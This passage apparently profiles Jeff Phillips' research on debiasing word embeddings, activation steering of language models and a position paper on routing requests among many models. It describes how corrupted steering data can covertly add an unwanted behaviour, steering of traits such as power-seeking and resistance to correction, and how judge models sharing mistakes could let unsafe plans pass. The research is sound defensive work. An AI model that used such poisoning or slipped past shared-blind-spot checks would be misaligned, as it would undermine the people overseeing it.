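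Dev and colleagues used templates with 164 occupations, 27 verbs and 184 objects to generate about two million such sentence pairs, all of which should be labelled neutral. The GloVe model labelled only 39% of them neutral. They then removed the component along the direction from "he" to "she" from every word vector and retrained the model. The share labelled neutral rose to 52%, and the share labelled neutral with a probability above 0.7 rose from 11% to 30%. Gains across their four measures ranged from 25% to 160%, while removing random directions instead changed the scores by −6% to +3.5%. Accuracy on the Stanford inference benchmark (SNLI) barely changed, from 86.98% to 87.20%.

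These results are stronger evidence for projection than the coherence scores are, because the sentences used neither "he" nor "she". The inference model still got about half the pairs wrong. Some of these errors may come from its training data, which also contains stereotypes.

The same procedure also reduced nationality and religion bias in GloVe. Before projection, the model assigned an average probability of 99.3% to a sentence about a "rude" person entailing the same sentence about an "Iraqi" person. Projection lowered this to 62.9%, a large improvement but still much too high.

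By then the best language programs used contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. ELMo computes three layers of vectors, and removing the bias direction from all three worked no better than removing a random direction. Removing it only from the first layer, a fixed table of word vectors, raised the average probability of a neutral answer from 0.417 to 0.488. For nationality and religion, though, the same change made the results worse. The authors suspected that the later layers might be reintroducing the bias from context.

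BERT splits many words into fragments, which makes a nationality direction hard to define, so they tested only gender. Projecting the input vectors of an already trained inference model slightly lowered neutrality. When they also applied the projection during fine-tuning, the average neutral probability rose from 0.421 to 0.516, with no loss of test accuracy.

### OSCaR: making two concepts independent

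Projection can also remove correct information about gender. A matriarch is a woman by definition, and the GloVe inference model assigned a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" entails "A woman sold a watch". After projection, the probability fell to 16%. A program that works out whom a pronoun refers to needs this kind of information.

Dev, Li, Phillips and Srikumar designed OSCaR, short for Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification, to break the link between gender and occupation without deleting either. They presented it at a language-processing conference in November 2021. The method finds one direction for gender and one for occupations, and changes only the plane that contains both, leaving the other 298 of the embedding's 300 dimensions as they were. It holds one direction fixed and turns the other until they are at right angles. Words in between turn by an intermediate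 amount, which keeps the change smooth. For example, if the two directions start 60 degrees apart, the second turns by 30 degrees, and a word halfway between them turns by 15.

To measure what gender information remains, Dev and colleagues wrote sentence pairs in which gender determines the answer, such as "The lady bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel". The table gives the shares of neutral pairs and valid entailments that the model classified correctly. RoBERTa is a refined version of BERT, and "repeated projection" is Ravfogel's method, applied only to RoBERTa's first layer.

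| Method | Neutral, GloVe | Entailed, GloVe | Neutral, RoBERTa | Entailed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 96.7% | 32.1% | 98.4% |
| Linear projection | 39.7% | 86.5% | 41.8% | 99.7% |
| Hard Debiasing | 32.7% | 89.1% | 35.6% | 98.6% |
| Repeated projection | 53.9% | 79.3% | 44.0% | 97.1% |
| OSCaR | 41.4% | 91.1% | 58.8% | 99.0% |

With GloVe, OSCaR removes about as much bias as linear projection and preserves more valid entailments. Some valid information is still lost: correct contradictions, such as a lady not being a man, fell from 88.8% to 75.9% with OSCaR and to 71.3% with linear projection. Repeated projection removes the most bias but also the most information. In RoBERTa, where fine-tuning can adjust the vectors afterwards, linear projection lost no valid entailments, so the original worry about losing information hardly applies. OSCaR's advantage there is removing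 much more of the bias.

### Iteration, and the choice of words

Prince Aboagye, another of Phillips's doctoral students, found that OSCaR doesn't always make two concept directions orthogonal. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization* (Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines each concept by two groups of words, such as male and female or pleasant and unpleasant, and uses the difference of their means as its direction. If all four groups lie far from the origin on the same side, rotating them about the origin moves them together and leaves the two directions at the wrong angle. In one example, repeating OSCaR ten times raised the inner product between the directions from 0.03 to 0.67.

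To fix this, they move the origin to the average of the four group means, rotate there, move back, and repeat. Two to four rounds are usually enough. In the same example, this lowered the WEAT score for gender and pleasantness from 0.610 to 0.026 and kept the gender groups as distinct as before. OSCaR lowered the score to 0.385, and linear projection raised it to 0.825.

The advantage shrank when Aboagye and colleagues repeated the comparison with longer word lists, using half of each list to set the directions and the other half for testing. For gender and career words, the score fell from 0.908 to 0.373, and repeated OSCaR without the change of origin did slightly better at 0.366. They also warn, citing Gonen and Goldberg, that removing all measured bias may not carry over to other applications. The clustering objection probably applies here too, since a rotation in one plane leaves most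 similarities between words almost unchanged.

All these methods depend on the words that define the directions. VERB, an open-source web tool by Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), lets a user try different words and watch the effect. It breaks each debiasing method into steps and shows how the word vectors move at each step. It offers four ways to find a direction, including the difference of means and a classifier's boundary, and the user can save the modified embedding. The team, which included researchers from Visa, also applied VERB to vectors that represent merchants in a payment network.

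For some groups, no adequate word list exists. The methods described here treat gender as a line with male at one end and female at the other. Phillips lists a November 2021 paper with Dev, Chang and three others, *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*. Aboagye and colleagues refer to it when explaining that they cover only male and female because researchers have not found suitable words to capture non-binary gender. In the OSCaR paper, Dev and colleagues add that non-binary identities are missing or poorly represented in embeddings, and that this omission can cause harm.

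## Steering language models and teaching AI ethics

Unlike a word embedding, a large language model computes new vectors, called activations, at each layer as it processes text. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 coordinates. As in an embedding, some directions correspond to traits of the text, such as rudeness or a preference for gaining power.

Phillips's recent work on language models is mostly about steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining by shifting its activations while it generates text. He has written three papers on steering in 2026, all with Amirali Abdullah of the consultancy Thoughtworks.

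### Contrastive steering

The usual method starts from a list of questions, each with one answer that shows a trait and one that doesn't. The researcher runs all the answers through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. Let μ₊ be the average activation for answers with the trait and μ₋ the average for the others. The steering vector is the difference of means, v = μ₊ − μ₋. When the model generates new text, a small piece of added code replaces each activation h at that layer with

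h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Typically α = 1 brings out the trait and α = −1 suppresses it. If μ₊ is (3, 2) and μ₋ is (1, 1), then v is (2, 1), and steering with α = 1 moves the activation (0, 4) to (2, 5). Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas debiasing by projection removes each vector's own component along the direction.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, credit the difference of means to both Dev and Phillips's 2019 bias paper and a 2022 paper on steering vectors by Nishant Subramani and colleagues. Phillips co-wrote the 2026 paper, so he is partly citing his own work. The credit to the 2019 paper is fair for the arithmetic, since its direction based on names was also a difference of means. But Dev and Phillips computed that direction from a fixed table of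 words and used it to remove information, not to generate text.

Other researchers trace the method to other work. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, identify the mean difference with "contrastive activation addition", which Nina Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, cite Bolukbasi's 2016 debiasing paper, among others, for the broader idea that concepts correspond to directions. Phillips's other two steering papers don't cite the 2019 work. Dev and Phillips were early to use a difference of means as a concept direction in language data, but the record doesn't show that they originated steering.

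The mean difference also works well as a steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with directions optimized to detect a concept. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detection direction was.

### Robust means and bad training data

A steering vector depends on two averages, and bad data can easily distort an average. In high dimensions, the distortion can be hard to detect. Suppose the data follow a standard bell curve in each of 4,096 dimensions. Nearly every point then lies about 64 units (the square root of 4,096) from the mean. If a tenth of the points are bad and all lie 64 units away in the same direction, they shift the average by about 6.4 units, even though none of them is unusually far from the mean.

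Robust mean estimation is the problem of recovering the true mean despite the bad data. Around 2016, computer scientists found the first fast algorithms whose error for such data is on the order of the bad fraction, here 0.1 instead of 6.4. The theory requires on the order of d/ε² points for *d* dimensions and a bad fraction ε, or about 410,000 in this example, but steering data sets often have about a thousand.

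Phillips had already studied this shortage with Cullen Anderson, an undergraduate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who came to Utah through a research programme. Their comparison of robust estimators on small, high-dimensional data sets appeared in February 2025. Several estimators worked even with far fewer points than the theory requires. Among the best were median of means, a method called quantum entropy scoring, and an estimator that Jasper Lee and Paul Valiant published in 2022. The Lee–Valiant estimator uses the ordinary mean to locate the central part of the data, gives points outside it less weight the farther out they are, and averages again. (Lee had also written a paper on kernel density estimates with Phillips.)

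In the March 2026 steering paper, Anderson and colleagues tested these estimators on three open language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using six behaviours that included power-seeking, survival instinct and resistance to correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs of answers, 800 for computing the steering vector and 200 for testing it. They replaced or altered a growing share of the training pairs and measured how strongly the model still preferred the answer showing the behaviour.

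Steering mostly still worked when 10% to 20% of the data were bad, but could fail badly beyond that. Random text did little harm, while wrong labels did more because they shorten the steering vector. If a fraction *p* of typical pairs have their labels swapped, the vector becomes (1 − 2p)v, which points the same way. It keeps 60% of its length when 20% of the labels are swapped, and only 20% when 40% are. Anderson and colleagues also found that the vector lost much of its length but changed direction little, and they point out that retuning the strength α would undo most of this damage.

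Bad data that consistently reflect another behaviour are more serious, because they change the steering vector's direction as well as shortening it. Steering can then bring out that other behaviour too, and the intended behaviour may change so little that nobody notices the addition.

Replacing both averages with the Lee–Valiant estimator undid most of the damage and barely affected performance on clean data. When the bad data were random text, the results matched those from the good data alone until about 30% of the data were bad. The estimator was least reliable when the second behaviour was correlated with the intended one, meaning that their steering vectors pointed in similar directions. In one such case it treated the good data as outliers and moved the vector closer to the unwanted behaviour.

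The other estimators that had done well in 2025 mostly gave the same result as the ordinary mean. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suspect that activations don't follow the bell curve these methods assume, and that having more dimensions than data points makes this worse. Making the training set ten times larger didn't change the results much, so lack of data is not the whole explanation. The success of one estimator out of several is an empirical finding that no theorem supports, and it may not carry over to other models or traits.

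Bhattarai and Alhanai offer a simpler check on the training data. They divide the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups. Across six models and 38 data sets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked. Swapped labels should lower the ratio, since they shorten the vector and spread out each group. The ratio might therefore also help detect bad data, though Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test it for that.

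### Curveball steering

Adding one vector everywhere assumes that a trait corresponds to the same direction throughout the activation space. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Curveball Steering*. To measure how curved the space is, they trained neural networks called autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates. Then, for random pairs of activations, they divided the length of the shortest path along the data by the straight-line distance. Many of the ratios were well above 1 for the four behaviours they examined.

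This evidence is weaker than it looks because the ratio's straight-line distance is defined in the compressed coordinates, while its path length reflects distances between the reconstructed activations. If reconstruction doubled every length, the ratio would be 2 even for flat data. A better reason to take curvature seriously is that other researchers have found that some concepts, such as the days of the week, form circles in activation space.

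Raval and colleagues' method uses kernel PCA, which moves the points into a larger space with a kernel's map φ and then applies principal component analysis. Curved patterns can become flat in the larger space. They use the polynomial kernel (⟨x, y⟩ + γ)^p, with *p* equal to 2 or 3.

With p = 2 and γ = 0, the map sends a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane to (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²). Suppose one group of points is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and another around a circle of radius 2, both centred on the origin. Both means are at the origin, so their difference is zero and ordinary steering does nothing. After the mapping, the means are (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (2, 0, 2). Moving along the difference between them pushes the original points outwards, in a different direction for each.

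Curveball steering applies this to activations:

1. Map the training activations with kernel PCA, average each group there, and scale the difference of means to length 1. This gives a direction z.
2. For each new token, map the current activation h to its kernel coordinates c.
3. Map c back to the activation space. The result differs from h because kernel PCA keeps only some of the information. Save the difference as the residual.
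4. Shift to c + αz, map that back, and add the residual.

The map back is approximate because most points in the larger space don't correspond to any activation. It estimates a suitable activation by taking a kernel-weighted average of training activations. The residual restores what the compression lost, and when α = 0 the result is exactly the original activation.

According to the abstract, Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering. The main experiment used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, each with at most 4 billion parameters. In the first four rows of the table, the score is the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. In the last four, it is the increase in another language model's rating of free-form answers, out of 100.

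| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

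Curveball wins ten of the 16 comparisons, ties one and loses five. It wins seven of the eight on multiple-choice behaviours but only three of the eight on free-form traits, so "consistently" is too strong. Its largest gain, on corrigibility in Phi, may partly reflect a poor setting for the linear baseline in the multiple-choice test. Linear steering moved none of Phi's four multiple-choice behaviours by more than 3 points, yet it raised the ratings for all four free-form traits by at least 61.

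Curveball does seem to help where curvature is high. On artificial data lying on spheres, it performed about the same as linear steering when curvature was low, but linear steering deteriorated sharply as curvature rose. Raval and colleagues also suggest predicting which method will suit a trait from the correlation between how far Curveball moves each activation and how far that activation is from its counterpart with the trait. Only self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking had clearly positive correlations, between 0.38 and 0.54, and Curveball outperformed linear steering on all three in both models. Corrigibility had a correlation of −0.42, which fits Curveball's loss on Llama but not its large win on Phi.

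Kernels have since entered steering by another route. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, call Curveball perhaps the closest method to their own. They give each activation x a score,

score(x) = average of K(x, b) − average of K(x, a),

where b runs over activations with the desired behaviour and a over those without it. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is one kernel density estimate minus another. The method moves x in the direction that raises the score fastest. With the plain inner product as the kernel, that direction is the difference of means. The score also has a close connection to the kernel distance, which Phillips had studied since 2010: apart from a constant factor, it is the function that best tells the two groups apart in the sense that defines the distance.

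### Steering along learned paths

Phillips's third steering paper, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, May 2026), treats steering as a choice of path between two activations. It starts with a Riemannian metric, a rule that sets the length of a small step in each direction at each point of the activation space. The shortest path between two activations is called a geodesic. If a given step has the same length everywhere, geodesics are straight lines and the result is linear steering.

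They argue that a step should carry a larger penalty when it changes the model's output more. Each output is a list of probabilities, and they compare two outputs using the Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary distance between the lists after taking the square root of every probability, divided by √2. Computing the penalty exactly requires repeated passes through the later layers of the model, so they instead train a small network to give each activation new coordinates in which ordinary distances approximate the Hellinger distances. An optimizer then finds a low-penalty path with 50 steps.

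An earlier method by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues fits a curve through the average activation for each answer, so it needs labelled data and the order of the answers. The new method needs only a list of possible answers. Oozeer and colleagues compared both methods and straight lines on questions like "What day is three days after Monday?" in Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, "deviation" measures how far the model's outputs stray from natural ones along the path, so lower is better. The last two columns give the probability of the intended answer at the end of the path, which is the same for the straight line and the fitted curve.

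| Task (possible answers) | Deviation, straight line | Deviation, fitted curve | Deviation, learned path | Final probability, other two | Final probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

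The learned path is more natural on the two small tasks but less natural on the two larger ones. It always gives the intended answer a higher final probability, but this is little evidence of the path's quality. The other two methods changed only 64 dimensions of the activation, while the learned path replaced all 4,096. Every path ends at the average activation for the target answer, so a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would have reached the same final probability. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge the unequal comparison and list this straight-line test as future work. When they restricted their own method to 64 dimensions, it didn't steer the model at all.

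The approximation worked well on the weekdays task, the only one where they also computed the exact cost. The approximate and exact paths differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. Finding one path took about 30 seconds with the approximation and three minutes with the exact cost, both far slower than adding a vector.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether steering is worth using when a user can simply tell the model what to do. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma models, including prompting, fine-tuning and the difference of means. No activation steering method expressed a concept more strongly than prompting without causing greater side effects, such as less fluent text or weaker performance on other tasks. Methods that train their intervention tended to do better than those that compute it directly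 from the data. Steering still has one practical advantage, which is that the user can adjust its strength continuously. Yang and colleagues list Curveball in their catalogue of methods but did not test it, so their results don't show how it would compare.

### "Beyond Monoliths"

In June 2025, before the steering papers, Phillips and nine other researchers argued in a position paper, *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), that the AI industry should not rely on a few large general-purpose models. They propose "expert orchestration", in which a program called a router sends each request to the most suitable of many models. The router uses ratings from other models, called judges, which assess the candidates for qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias.

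They argue that it is safer to split a complex request into steps and give them to different models. One model might write a plan, a second check it, and others carry it out. People or supervising models can inspect the work between steps, no single model controls the whole task, and an untrustworthy model is easy to replace. They also argue that companies racing to release the best general model have an economic incentive to play down its risks. A company that runs a router earns trust by measuring other companies' models accurately, so it has an incentive to publish what it finds.

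Much of this depends on the judges making independent mistakes. The group cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter if the voters are independent and usually right. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time reach the correct majority verdict 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. The group concedes that many specialized models will derive from the same few foundation models, which makes shared mistakes likely, so an unsafe plan could pass every check.

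The group also lists the objection that the router could become a new centre of power, but doesn't answer it. The experiments they cite show that routing can improve quality or reduce cost, but don't test whether it makes systems safer. The group suggests that orchestration could produce human-level general AI sooner than single models would, which would leave less time to develop safeguards.

Six of the ten authors are affiliated with Martian, a company that builds model routers, so the proposal fits the company's business. Phillips also acknowledges funding from Martian.AI in the robustness and Curveball papers, along with the National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation. The paper presents the group's position and doesn't identify which arguments came from Phillips or how strongly he holds each one.

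### Teaching ethics

In spring 2021, Phillips taught Ethics in Data Science, a course listed under both computer science and data science at Utah.

In April 2026 Phillips helped organize and run a workshop on AI ethics at the University of Utah with C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher there who has written about how scores and metrics can distort people's values. The university's Responsible AI Initiative sponsored it. He writes on his homepage that they are building a curriculum on AI and ethics and hope to hold more events like it.
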